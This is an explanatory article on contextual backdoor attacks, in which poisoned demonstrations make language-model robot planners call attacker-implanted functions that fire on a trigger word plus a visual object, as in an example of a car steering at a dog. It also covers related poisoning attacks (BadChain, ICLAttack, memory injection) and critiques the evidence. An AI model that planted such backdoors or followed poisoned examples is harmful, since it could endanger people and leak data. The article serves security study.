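# Contextual backdoors: poisoned examples that make language models write compromised robot programs

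## How do language models write robot programs, and what is a backdoor?

A contextual backdoor is a hidden fault in a robot's program. An attacker plants it by tampering with the worked examples that a language model reads before it writes the program, which causes the model to write the fault in. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and tested the attack on three published systems and on real vehicles. It is still the main source of direct evidence. The attack depends on a way of programming robots that developed in 2022 and 2023, and the idea of a backdoor comes from older work on image classifiers.

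### Programs from a few examples

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it is given. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) illustrates this with a translation example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, receives two English greetings with their French equivalents, then "good evening" on its own, and completes the pattern with "bonsoir".

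The same trick works when the right-hand side is a program. Each example then pairs an instruction with the code that carries it out, and such a pair is called a demonstration. A prompt for a household robot might hold two of them, followed by a new instruction:

```python
# microwave the bread
go_to('kitchen')
pick_up('bread')
open('microwave')
put_in('bread', 'microwave')
close('microwave')
switch_on('microwave')

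# put the cup away
go_to('living room')
pick_up('cup')
go_to('kitchen')
open('cabinet')
put_in('cup', 'cabinet')

# put the parcel from the hallway in the cabinet
```

A capable model would continue with something like this:

```python
go_to('hallway')
pick_up('parcel')
go_to('kitchen')
open('cabinet')
put_in('parcel', 'cabinet')
```

The bread task comes from Liu and colleagues, and the rest is a made-up illustration. The new instruction does not mention the kitchen, so the model can only have taken the cabinet's location from the second demonstration, along with the function names and the step of opening a cabinet before putting things in it. The model can use anything in the demonstrations, good or bad, in its answer.

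These five lines contain very little robotics. To carry out `pick_up('parcel')`, a robot has to find the parcel with a camera, plan a path for its arm and close its gripper. The code for all of that is in the body of the function, in a library written beforehand. The model works from the function's name. Gupta and Kembhavi chose descriptive names such as "Select" and "Replace" so that GPT-3 could infer what each function does. A user who looks over the finished program often sees only the names too.

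Liu and colleagues write the process in two steps, which in slightly tidied notation are

$$y = \arg\max_{y'} F\big(y' \mid T, (I_1, P_1), \dots, (I_n, P_n), x\big), \qquad d = A(y, E).$$

Here $F$ is the language model, $T$ is a description of the task, each $(I_j, P_j)$ is a demonstration made of an instruction and its program, and $x$ is the user's new instruction. The model returns the program $y$ to which it assigns the highest probability. The robot or software agent $A$ then runs $y$ in its surroundings $E$, producing the behaviour $d$. In this scheme the surroundings affect only the second step, so the model can write a program without seeing the room in which it will run. The program can still contain instructions to look around and act on what it finds.

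Developers rarely write new demonstrations for each request and instead draw them from a stored set, called a demonstration pool. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs by hand for 31 questions about images and showed the model a random subset each time, partly to save money. Accuracy on their validation questions rose as they put more demonstrations in the prompt. Liu and colleagues built a pool of 100 for their simulated experiments and showed the model eight at a time. For their vehicles, they showed it 12 out of roughly 50. So a few examples, which the user may never have looked at, determine how the model writes the program.

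The style of those examples affects how well the plans work. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) tested an early household planner in *ProgPrompt*. They gave GPT-3 three example programs that contained explanatory comments and checks such as "if the robot is not near the salmon, find the salmon first". The resulting plans fully succeeded 34% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the researchers removed both the comments and the checks from the examples.

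### The three systems that Liu and colleagues attacked

In a code-writing planner, a language model turns an instruction into a program that a robot runs. Two of the three systems in the study are code-writing planners. The third handles images and does not involve a robot.

ProgPrompt, a household planner by Singh and colleagues, gives the model an unfinished Python file. The file starts with a line that imports the robot's available actions, followed by a list of the objects in the home, up to three complete example programs, and the name of a new function, such as `microwave_salmon`, for the model to fill in. The import line discourages the model from inventing actions the robot lacks, and moving to a different robot mostly means replacing that line. Singh and colleagues tested ProgPrompt in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activity in which each home holds 115 objects and the agent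 can take actions such as walking, grabbing, opening and switching things on. They also tested it on a real robot arm with a single action, which grabs one object and puts it in or on another.

They scored plans in three ways, and Liu and colleagues later reused all three. Success rate is the share of runs that achieve every goal of the task. Executability is the share of steps in the plan that the simulator can carry out, whether or not they help. Goal conditions recall gives partial credit for the goals a run achieved. These scores can differ widely. On "microwave salmon", 76% of the steps were executable, but none of the five runs succeeded. This is partly because the simulator compares the final state with a single correct answer, so a robot that leaves the salmon on the wrong surface fails.

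*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses programs that control movement in finer detail. It aims to let a robot arm follow free-form requests without a fixed menu of movements. For example, when asked to open the top drawer while watching out for a vase, GPT-4 writes code that calls a vision system to locate the handle and the vase, then fills in a three-dimensional grid of the workspace, 100 cells to a side. The values in the grid attract the gripper to cells near the handle and repel it from cells around the vase. A conventional motion planner searches the grid for a good path, and the arm takes the first step. The planner then recalculates the path, repeating this five times a second.

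VoxPoser uses separate prompts to split the request into sub-tasks, decide which maps each sub-task needs, and write the individual maps. Each prompt has its own 5 to 20 examples. The code for a sub-task stays the same while the arm moves, so the system can store it and rerun it on fresh camera data without calling the model again. Because of this two-step scheme, a person can shove the vase across the table and the arm will adjust without new code. Huang and colleagues report 88% success on five real-world tasks, and 70% when they disturbed the scene. A version limited to simple ready-made movements succeeded 24% of the time, and 0% when the scene was disturbed.

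Visual Programming (VisProg) answers questions about pictures and edits them. To replace a red car with a blue one, its language model writes a short program that segments the image, selects the segment matching "red car" and repaints it. The model writes the program without seeing the picture. Each line calls one of 20 modules, some neural networks and some ordinary image-processing routines. A developer can add a module by writing a Python class and registering it. Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on questions about a single image, true-or-false statements about pairs of images, tagging people and objects by name, and editing.

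Gupta and Kembhavi present this as a gain in transparency, because a user can read the program to check its logic and look at a visual summary of every step. A user can do both, but reading the program shows only which modules run and in what order, not what happens inside them. The summary of each step comes from a method that the module's author wrote.

Liu and colleagues classify all three as embodied agents. Results on VisProg are good evidence about what a model can be led to write, but much weaker evidence about what a physical robot would do.

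### How planners of this kind look in 2026

The same basic layout still appears in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of security threats by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026). A planning module breaks a command into steps, and a translation module turns the steps into function calls, Python scripts or motor commands. The hardware executes these, and a feedback loop then sends the results back to the model.

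Newer designs differ most from the early ones in that loop. *MoCaP* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose model writes a Python program, runs it, and uses the resulting diagnostics and a fresh camera view to write the next one. If the robot cannot prepare its arm for a grasp, the grasp does not run and the model can try another approach. The benchmark paper *CaP-X* (2026) reports that repeated attempts, structured feedback from execution and automatic creation of new skills make such systems considerably more robust. But in one benchmark that the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses, programs written by people averaged 88.5%, and no model matched them in a single pass. The models also did worse as the researchers removed the more powerful ready-made functions.

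Some current agents depend less on a fixed library. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) gives a model a command line, a file system and documents that describe known procedures, and the model writes additional vision and control code itself. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) mentions a system that saves its successful repairs in a skill library for reuse.

Newer designs keep two features of the older ones that matter for backdoors. Once a program starts, its code determines what happens next, and the model cannot intervene until the program returns. The model also still relies on stored material, although that may now be a skill library or a procedure document instead of a list of instruction-and-program pairs. Anyone who can write to such a store probably has some influence over later programs, but experiments on the 2022 and 2023 designs do not settle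 how much.

### Backdoors, and three ways of measuring them

The classic example of a backdoor is in an image classifier. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise road signs, and an attacker slips pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker into the training set, each labelled "speed limit". The network trained on this poisoned set learns to associate the sticker with the wrong label. It classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test, but it misclassifies any stop sign that has the sticker, which is called the trigger. A backdoor differs from an ordinary defect because the network misbehaves on a cue the attacker chose and behaves well otherwise.

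A contextual backdoor keeps that conditional pattern but puts the poison in the demonstrations instead of the training set. The version that Liu and colleagues built uses two triggers. The text trigger is a word in the user's instruction that makes the model write a compromised program. The visual trigger is an object in the robot's surroundings that makes that program misbehave when it runs.

Three measures describe how well such an attack works. An invented test, with 50 trials in each condition, shows how to read them:

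| Condition | What the tester counts | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trigger in the instruction, visual trigger in the scene | Robot does what the attacker wants | 40 of 50 | Attack success rate (ASR): 80% |
| No text trigger in the instruction | Model writes a compromised program anyway | 5 of 50 | False-ASR: 10% |
| No trigger of either kind | Robot does its normal task correctly | 30 of 50 | Clean accuracy (CA): 60% |

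An attacker wants the first figure to be high, the second to be low, and the third to be close to the system's score before poisoning. If the unpoisoned system had completed 32 of the 50 tasks, the attack would have lowered clean accuracy by four percentage points, which few users would notice.

ASR combines two steps, the model writing a compromised program and the robot's camera detecting the trigger object. In the invented test, the model might have written a compromised program in 44 of the 50 trials, and the camera might then have missed the trigger object in four of them. The ASR would still be 80%, and that number alone would not show whether the model or the camera had made an attack fail. False-ASR counts compromised programs rather than harmful actions, and a program that the model compromises by mistake does no harm until the trigger object appears. None of the three numbers measures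 how easily a person or a scanner could spot the fault.

Clean accuracy needs the most care because it means different things for different systems. For ProgPrompt, it consists of success rate, executability and goal conditions recall, and for VisProg, it is the score on each image task. The baselines are also a problem. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, but their "no attack" scores for VisProg (62.4, 50.5, 66.4 and 77.6%) exactly match those Gupta and Kembhavi published for GPT-3. Gupta and Kembhavi got the first two by majority vote over five runs, and the other two by rewording the instructions by hand after looking at the errors. (The 77.6% is a precision score, which ignores objects the system failed to tag.) The ProgPrompt baseline of 0.18, 0.68 and 0.42 also matches Singh and colleagues' results for GPT-3 when the examples had no comments or checks.

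So many exact matches across different models are very unlikely to be chance. The baselines probably came from the original papers rather than fresh runs. If so, the gap between "no attack" and "attacked" reflects changes in model and set-up as well as the poisoning, and a small gap is weaker evidence than it appears that the attack leaves normal work intact.

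## What must the attacker control, and how does the hidden behaviour reach the robot?

Liu and colleagues explain the attack using the example of a self-driving car controlled by a code-writing planner. The attacker wants the car to drive normally until it sees a dog, and then crash.

### The driving example

The attacker starts by poisoning demonstrations. A poisoned demonstration pairs an ordinary driving instruction containing the word "slowly" with a program that calls a function named `slow_down`. The clean demonstrations contain neither the word nor the function call. The model learns to link the two from the examples alone, just as it picks up function names.

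A user who doesn't know about this asks the car to "go forward slowly and stop before the bus". The model writes a loop that calls `slow_down` until the camera finds a bus, followed by a command to stop. This is sensible code that an honest programmer might have written for the same request.

The harmful part is the body of `slow_down`, which the attacker wrote and the user does not see. The function first sets a low speed, as its name suggests, then checks whether the car's camera system can find a dog. If there is one, the function steers the car towards the dog and accelerates. The program calls the function inside a loop, so the check repeats until the bus comes into view.

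```
Demonstrations    some pair "slowly" with a call to slow_down      [attacker]
      |
Instruction       "go forward slowly and stop before the bus"      [user]
      |
Program           call slow_down until the bus is in view, stop    [model]
      |
slow_down runs    drive slowly, and look for a dog                 [attacker]
      |
      +-- no dog: the car carries on slowly and stops
      +-- dog:    the car turns towards the dog and speeds up
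```

The language model has no part in the last two steps. The word "dog" does not have to appear in the demonstrations, the instruction or the program. The model learns only to connect a word with a function call, and the connection between a dog and a crash exists only in the attacker's function. In the notation used earlier for code-writing planners, the attack is

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y'} F\big(y' \mid T, \hat{D}, x_t\big), \qquad d^{*} = A(y^{*}, E_v),$$

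where $\hat{D}$ is the set of demonstrations with the poisoned ones mixed in, $x_t$ is an instruction that contains the trigger word, and $E_v$ is the surroundings with the trigger object in them. The result is a compromised program $y^{*}$ and a harmful action $d^{*}$.

The poison can affect the robot's movement only if it ends up in the part of the model's output that the robot executes. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) reports experiments with robots that took commands in JSON, a structured text format, from models that the researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning. When the researchers planted a backdoor only in the model's written reasoning, the model still issued the command the user had asked for, and the robot moved as intended. When they planted it in the JSON command itself, the robot carried out the malicious movement. A function call in a program is automatically part of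 what the robot executes, because the robot runs the program line by line.

The simulated attacks by Liu and colleagues follow the same pattern. In the household planner ProgPrompt, the trigger words were "put", "give" and "set", and the visual trigger was a blue mobile phone on the coffee table. The implanted function was `enter`, for going into a room. When a user asked for a banana, the robot threw the phone in the bin. In VoxPoser, the trigger words were colours, and the hidden code was in `generate_map`, which builds the maps that steer the arm. The arm then went for the wrong object, such as a tomato that the user wanted to keep. In the image system VisProg, a function called `HOI` (human-object interaction) changed the answer to a question about a picture to "dog".

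### Why the attack uses two triggers

If the attacker relied on the word alone, the car would crash the first time anyone asked it to drive slowly, probably during testing, and the developers would look for the cause. If the attacker relied on the dog alone, the model would have to call `slow_down` in every program, even when slowing down makes no sense for the request, which would degrade ordinary driving and make the programs look odd.

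The fault causes harm only when both triggers are present, and a developer has no reason to try that combination, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. A tester who says "slowly" on a track with no dog sees the car slow down. A tester who drives past a dog after asking the car to "go straight" gets a program that never calls the function.

The user, not the attacker, chooses the words of the command. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier robot backdoors that respond to made-up words such as "herical". No ordinary user would type that, so the attacker has to get it into the command somehow. Liu and colleagues chose words that fit the task, so an innocent user supplies the trigger without knowing it. Because a user might never say one particular word, they used a set of near-synonyms. For driving, the set was "slowly", "gradually", "carefully" and "tardily". They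 picked these by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of what words mean. The trigger can be any word in the set, anywhere in the instruction.

A common trigger word makes the attack easier to set off but less selective. People often ask household robots to put things somewhere, so with "put" as the trigger, a large share of ordinary requests would produce a compromised program. Only the absence of a blue phone would then prevent the hidden behaviour.

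### Why any dog sets it off

The implanted function contains an ordinary program branch that uses the robot's object detector to check for a "dog" and acts on the result. The detector is a neural network that has already learned to recognise dogs of many breeds, sizes and poses, so all of them trigger the same branch. No network has to learn to react to a new trigger, as one did with the yellow sticker on the stop sign.

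This saves the attacker from having to design a special pattern or get a particular object past the user. In the vehicle tests, the trigger was a "helmet dog" measuring 122 by 173 millimetres for a small laboratory car and 210 by 297 millimetres (A4 size) for a full-size vehicle. Those dimensions suggest a printed picture.

The same breadth makes the attack hard to aim, because a real dog on the pavement would set off the function as readily as the attacker's picture, at a time and place the attacker did not choose. A rarer object, or a narrower description such as "blue cellphone", gives the attacker more control, as long as the detector can tell it apart from similar things. A common object needs no planting but is likely to expose the fault sooner. Detector errors can also stop the attack, as in two of the ten attack trials with the full-size vehicle, where the camera system failed to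 recognise the dog because of its distance and angle.

### Five kinds of harm

Crashing is one of five goals, called attack modes, that an attacker can build into the implanted function. Liu and colleagues designed the modes to cover the three things that computer security traditionally protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Attack mode | What the hidden code does | Example from the study | What sets it off |
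|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious behaviour | Makes the robot take an action the attacker chose | A car turns towards a dog and accelerates | A dog in view |
| Loss of availability | Wastes computing power, so the agent responds slowly or hangs | An image editor generates large, irrelevant pictures in the background | Running the program |
| Shutdown | Switches the robot off, so later commands have no effect | A small car disables its own motor driver | The trigger object in view |
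| Biased content | Makes the agent produce discriminatory output | Asked to colour the "important people" in a photo, an image editor picks out only the white man | People in the picture |
| Privacy extraction | Copies what the camera sees and sends it to the attacker | A small car uploads images that contain faces | A face in view |

The two-trigger design fits malicious behaviour and shutdown well, but the other three modes less well. In privacy extraction, the visual trigger is any human face, so the attacker does not have to place anything. In the availability example, the extra work happens whenever the program runs, whatever the camera sees. Liu and colleagues tested availability and biased content only on VisProg, so there is no direct evidence of either mode on a robot.

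Most of their experiments, including the main comparisons on all three systems, use malicious behaviour.

### What has to be in place

The attacker does not need to see the language model's weights or touch its training data. The attack does need three other things.

- **Influence over the demonstrations.** Liu and colleagues write that poisoning a very small portion of them is enough. Their default, however, was to poison half, and in the vehicle tests they poisoned 6 of the 12 examples shown to the model.
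- **A function on the robot.** The implanted function has to exist before any program can call it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this would happen during a regular system update, when the attacker adds the function and gives users a plausible description of it. The function also needs access to the camera and the motors.
- **An object in the scene.** Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add or change objects where the robot works. This is easy on a public road and harder in a private home, unless the trigger is something the household already owns.

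The attacker also depends on a user saying a trigger word and on the system putting the poisoned examples in that user's prompt.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack because the attacker cannot see inside the model. The robot security survey by Huang and colleagues uses the term for a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the system and can only give the robot voice or text commands. The survey's grey-box attacker may know which model plans the tasks and how it connects to the robot, but has no access to low-level parts such as motor controllers. An attacker who installs code that disables a motor driver has more access to the robot than either of these.

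### Two claims that do not fit together

The attacker must manipulate the agent, since Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker "implants the functional module into the agent" during an update. In the same threat model, they present the attack as "eliminating the need for manual program contamination or agent manipulation". That holds only for the generated programs, which nobody edits by hand because the model writes the bad call itself.

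An attacker who can install code on a robot could put the dog check in the function that turns the wheels. Every program would then run the check without needing a language model, so it is unclear why the attacker would use demonstrations.

The best answer I can construct from the way these planners work concerns functions that nothing calls yet.

A newly installed function does nothing until a program calls it. In a code-writing planner, the model writes those programs and tends to call the functions that its demonstrations call. Poisoned demonstrations would therefore make the model call the new function, but only for requests that contain the chosen word. That would help an attacker who can add a function but cannot change the existing ones, such as the supplier of an add-on.

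This explanation doesn't fit the study's biased-content test, in which the attacker alters `SELECT`, one of VisProg's standard modules. Clean programs call `SELECT` too, so the altered version would run whether or not the instruction contained a trigger word, and the poisoned demonstrations would add little.

The other difficulty is how the infected model, as Liu and colleagues call it, would reach a victim. In one of their scenarios, the attacker downloads a pre-trained model, injects the backdoor through in-context learning and publishes the result on a lookalike website. But in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so a victim who downloads the model gets a clean one. The scenario of infecting a commercial model through its online interface has a similar flaw, because poisoned examples in one customer's prompt don't affect the replies other customers get.

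Both scenarios make sense if the attacker distributes a package instead of a model. The package could combine a preset prompt containing the poisoned examples with either the original weights or a connection to a commercial model. Its users would be the victims. Liu and colleagues warn of consequences for "millions of downstream users", but the package itself would need millions of users, however popular the underlying model was. An attacker who wanted to publish an altered model would have to train it, which would make the result a weight-level backdoor.

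### Third-party controllers and shared libraries

The assumptions best fit a wrapper, a product in which one company puts its own instructions and code around another company's language model. In the threat model of Obidov and colleagues, a provider offers a robot controller of this kind as an online service, and customers can send it requests but cannot read all of the provider's instructions to the model. They compare it to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a third party has given its own instructions.

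Obidov and colleagues' attack is simpler than the contextual backdoor. The provider adds a rule to the model's standing instructions, telling it to issue a particular command after the robot has made a rare sequence of three movements. They tested this on simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room, with an emergency stop as the malicious command. They inserted the three movements into the robot's action history themselves after 20 steps. In ten trials for each combination of robot, model and room, the attack failed only once, when the robot started so close to the door that it left before the trigger arrived.

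The controller in that study sent simple commands directly to the robot, and "stop" was already one of them, so a dishonest provider needed no implanted function. A provider who also supplies the robot's software could install such a function, which would meet both of the harder assumptions that Liu and colleagues make.

In the vehicle tests, Liu and colleagues had the same position as such a provider. They wrote the demonstration pool for the small car, and for the full-size vehicle they adapted the control functions and connected them to GPT-3.5-turbo. The results are good evidence of what a dishonest provider could do, but they don't show how an outsider would get the same access.

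An outsider could plausibly get in through a shared library of prompts or robot skills. A new function is of little use to a code-writing planner unless the prompt also shows how to use it, so a publisher would naturally include example programs. A developer who installs the package has a good reason to copy those examples into the planner's demonstration pool, and the attacker would then have supplied both the function and the poisoned demonstrations in one download. Liu and colleagues did not test this route.

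### Example stores that users can write to

Some robots add to their own examples as people use them. HELPER, a household agent described in *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023), saves programs that have worked. A user can explain once that "the Mary cleaning" means washing two plates and two cups in the sink. When the user later asks for the Mary cleaning, HELPER retrieves the program it saved and adds it to the examples in the prompt.

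Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction*, gave the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 a store of past interactions that it can correct after mistakes. If the robot brings a sponge for cleaning the top of the fridge and the user points out that a ladder is also needed, a second language model rewrites the interaction as it should have gone. The robot saves the corrected version and retrieves it for similar requests.

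Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, take this further with a robot arm that runs on Claude Opus 4.6. Their system turns each user correction into a "skill", a short written rule or code pattern, and loads every stored skill into the prompt before it writes any program. In a test with six people, skills from an earlier task cut the average number of corrections per trial from 4.67 to 0.83. A skill learned on one task can therefore change programs for another, and a malicious skill presumably would too. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the teams behind the two earlier robots studied attacks.

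Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) did study an attack on a store of this kind in *FDI* (feedback data injection), although the system they attacked wrote ordinary software. That system was Jigsaw, which writes code for Pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. When a user corrects Jigsaw's code, the system can save the request and the correction as a new example. For each later request, it shows the model the four most similar examples. Jigsaw is not publicly available, so Sun and colleagues rebuilt it around GPT-3.5, including its rules for rejecting unsuitable corrections.

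Sun and colleagues then acted as malicious users and submitted 94 corrections, each with a harmful comment added to the code. The system stored 88 of them. They then sent 340 test requests. The system retrieved at least one poisoned example for 176 of these when it compared requests by their wording, and for 218 when it used a neural network to compare them. But the model did what the attacker wanted for only 0.6% to 8.8% of requests, depending on the comment and the retrieval method.

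A further test helps explain the low figures. Two of the four harmful comments relied on imitation. The examples contained an unwanted line, such as a link, and the attack succeeded if the model copied it. This kind of attack is the closest match to a poisoned demonstration. Sun and colleagues fixed how many of the four examples in the prompt were poisoned and measured how often the model copied the line.

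| Poisoned examples out of four | How often the model copied the unwanted line |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.4% |
| 2 | 4–14% |
| 3 | 37–60% |
| 4 | 95–97% |

In the test of the whole system, three poisoned examples appeared together for only six of the 340 requests, and only with the wording-based method. An attacker who submits feedback can easily get examples into the store, but has trouble getting enough of them into one prompt. An attacker who controls the whole pool can set how much of the prompt is poisoned, as Liu and colleagues did. With half the prompt poisoned, their attack also did far better than the copied lines did, but they had optimised their examples for the purpose and were attacking different tasks.

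Sun and colleagues also attacked a code-completion model that keeps training on user feedback, which puts the backdoor in the model's weights. With nine poisoned samples among 85,082, the three backdoors they tried worked 20.5% to 68.6% of the time. These backdoors disappeared after a few rounds of training on clean feedback, and repeating the injection brought them back. With a hundred times as many poisoned samples, two of the three still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean rounds. Training does not remove a poisoned example from a store, so it stays until someone deletes it, although newer and more similar examples may displace it from the prompt. The researchers ran both experiments on systems they had built, to avoid attacking commercial services with real users.

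Many software agents keep a memory of past tasks and use the records as demonstrations, which attackers can poison. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could write to this memory directly, but *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes one that plants records through ordinary queries. It reports success rates of over 95% for planting a record and over 70% for the whole attack on most datasets. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), these figures come largely from idealised or controlled settings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that writing to memory and retrieving from it more aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

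For a robot, access to the example store would usually give an attacker only part of what the contextual backdoor needs. An ordinary user can contribute an example but cannot normally install a function, so any malicious behaviour would have to be visible in the program itself or come from misusing functions the robot already has. If the store also holds reusable code, a single entry could supply both the function and an example of how to call it. None of these studies tested that on a robot.

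## How are a few poisoned examples made to work?

An attack that only adds a trigger word and a call to the implanted function to some demonstrations is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tried this with eight randomly chosen examples on NLVR, a VisProg task in which the system judges statements about pairs of images, the attack succeeded 20.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 90.5% when they had other language models reword the examples first.

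### A contest between two prompts

The rewording method borrows from generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing realistic images. One neural network makes imitations, a second tries to tell them from real pictures, and training improves both. *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) applied the idea to prompts for a harmless purpose, getting better answers from a model. It keeps the weights fixed and changes only the prompts. A third model, the prompt modifier, proposes several variants of an instruction or example, and the procedure keeps the one that improves the score most.

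Liu and colleagues turned this into an attack. GPT-3.5-turbo was the target model, which writes the programs, and Davinci-002, another OpenAI model, was the judge, which scores them. Two modifiers, both GPT-3.5-turbo, reworded the text that the target and the judge read. Each of the 20 rounds has three steps:

1. The target model reads a sample of demonstrations and writes a program for a test instruction, with or without the trigger word.
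2. The judge scores that program. Its own prompt contains example programs with marks attached.
3. One modifier rewords the demonstrations so that the target model's programs will score higher. The other rewords the judge's prompt so that the judge will separate those programs more sharply from the ones in the attacker's pool.

In slightly tidied notation, the contest is

$$\min_{P_G}\,\max_{P_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{data}}\Big[\log D(P_D, x, y)+\log\big(1-D(P_D, x, F(P_G,x))\big)\Big].$$

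$P_G$ is the prompt that holds the demonstrations, and $P_D$ is the judge's prompt. $F(P_G,x)$ is the program that the target model writes for instruction $x$, and $D$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Each pair $(x,y)$ is an instruction and its program from the attacker's pool. The first term is high when the judge gives a good score to a program from the pool, and the second is high when it gives a poor score to a program that the target model wrote. The judge's modifier tries to raise both terms. The other modifier can affect only the second term, and lowers it by getting the target model to write programs that score as well as those in the pool.

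Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a program from the pool and 0.2 to one from the target model. With natural logarithms, the total is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. Better-worded demonstrations might raise the second score to 0.7, lowering the total to −1.31. A better prompt for the judge might change the two scores to 0.85 and 0.4, and the total rises to −0.67.

The formula has no term for a malicious call. The attacker's aim seems to come in through the pool, where half of the programs contain the call. If the judge treats the whole pool as genuine, the target model scores well by calling the implanted function when the trigger word appears and leaving it out otherwise. But Liu and colleagues also describe marking clean examples 1 and poisoned examples 0 in the judge's prompt. With those labels, the target model could score well by always writing clean programs, which would defeat the attack.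 They do not reconcile the two descriptions, so the formula explains how the search is organised better than why it produces a working attack.

The modifiers may change only the natural-language instructions in the demonstrations and the task descriptions. They do not edit the example programs, because doing so might introduce faults the attacker did not intend. The weights of all the models also stay fixed. The search therefore produces only text, which the attacker can prepare in advance, and the call to the implanted function remains visible in every poisoned demonstration.

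To help the search, Liu and colleagues told the modifiers to reason step by step by picking words to change, proposing variants and explaining how each change should affect the score.

### Which part does the work

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the result on NLVR.

| Version of the method | ASR | False-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's feedback and step-by-step reasoning | 90.5% | 9.5% |
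| Judge's feedback only | 78.4% | 10.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Randomly chosen examples, no optimisation | 20.6% | 12.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the judge's feedback. A modifier that reasoned about its wording without a score had no evidence of whether the wording worked on the target model, and it did barely better than no optimisation. Adding reasoning to the feedback gained about 12 points. The gain from reasoning is less certain, because another test of the same attack on the same task gave 95.2%, so differences of around five points may be noise.

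False-ASR hardly changed across the four versions, which all wrote a compromised program for roughly one in ten instructions without a trigger word. On this task, then, the optimisation made the model's response to the trigger word more reliable but hardly more selective.

Unoptimised examples do not always fail as badly as in the last row. An older attack that Liu and colleagues adapted as a baseline reached 67.2% on NLVR without any such search, although its False-ASR was 56.0%. They ran the ablation only on this image task, so there is no matching breakdown for either robot planner or for the vehicles.

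The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) lists the contextual backdoor among reasoning-based attacks. The label fits the preparation, where the modifiers reason about wording, better than the attack itself, where the target model does not have to write out any reasoning before its program.

### How many examples count as a few

Liu and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 100 examples in their pool. With a poisoning ratio of 0.5, four of the eight examples in the prompt are poisoned. That is far fewer than an attacker would normally need to poison a training set, but it is half of what the model is shown about the task.

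The share of poisoned examples in a prompt can differ from the share in the pool. If a planner drew eight examples at random from a pool that was half poisoned, exactly four would be poisoned in under 30% of prompts, and two or fewer in about 13%. An attack that depends on the share in the prompt would then work better for some requests than for others.

Liu and colleagues varied the ratio from one poisoned example in eight to all eight. ASR rose throughout, and so did False-ASR. They attributed the rise in False-ASR to a lack of clean examples, and the driving case shows why that is plausible. With four poisoned examples and four clean ones, the rule "call `slow_down` when the instruction says slowly" fits all eight, while "always call `slow_down`" fits only the four poisoned ones. If all eight are poisoned, both rules fit equally well, so the attacker needs some clean examples to show that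 the call depends on the word.

Some of the faulty programs had bugs unrelated to the implanted function. For example, when asked to find a cat and follow it, the model wrote a loop that repeated the same movements forever. Liu and colleagues saw bugs like this with and without poisoning, and most often when the poisoning ratio was one in eight or lower. They do not explain why less poisoning went with more ordinary bugs.

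### Earlier attacks through examples

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, an earlier method that plants backdoors through demonstrations in a simpler setting, text classification. ICLAttack adds a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D film to some of the negative reviews in the prompt. When a positive review contains the same sentence, the model tends to call it negative. The average success rate was 95.0% across three classification tasks on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On the OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than five percentage points.

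Every poisoned example in that attack has the right label, since the reviews are negative. A person checking the examples one at a time would find no mistake, because the fault is a pattern across several of them. The same is true of examples that pair "slowly" with `slow_down`.

Simply pairing a trigger with the attacker's answer stops working on harder problems. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) added a trigger phrase to some example questions on arithmetic, common sense and letter puzzles, and changed the answers to match the attacker's goal. This succeeded at most 18.3% of the time on any model. They then used examples that included reasoning steps and inserted an extra step before the altered answer, such as multiplying the result by 2.1. Average success rose to 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on Google's PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2.

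These figures measure how often the model reproduces the extra step. Its final answer matched the attacker's target less often. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4 reproduced the step in 82.4% of cases but gave the intended wrong answer in 47.1%, partly because it often got the underlying problem wrong.

Xiang and colleagues think the extra step links the trigger to the answer. When they asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase, it described the phrase as standing for a specific operation if the demonstrations included the step, and as having no significant role if they didn't. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a second test also supports this explanation. When the researchers shuffled the steps within each demonstration, the attack's success rate on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 97.0% to 37.7%, although clean accuracy also dropped,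 from 91.2% to 83.6%.

A program already contains a bridging step, because the function call visibly follows from the instruction. In the driving case, the word and the function name also mean nearly the same thing, which probably helps. This similarity cannot be essential, though, because the attack still reached 90.5% on VisProg, where the trigger words were colours and the implanted function, `HOI`, has no obvious connection with colour. Liu and colleagues did not test how much a good match between word and function adds.

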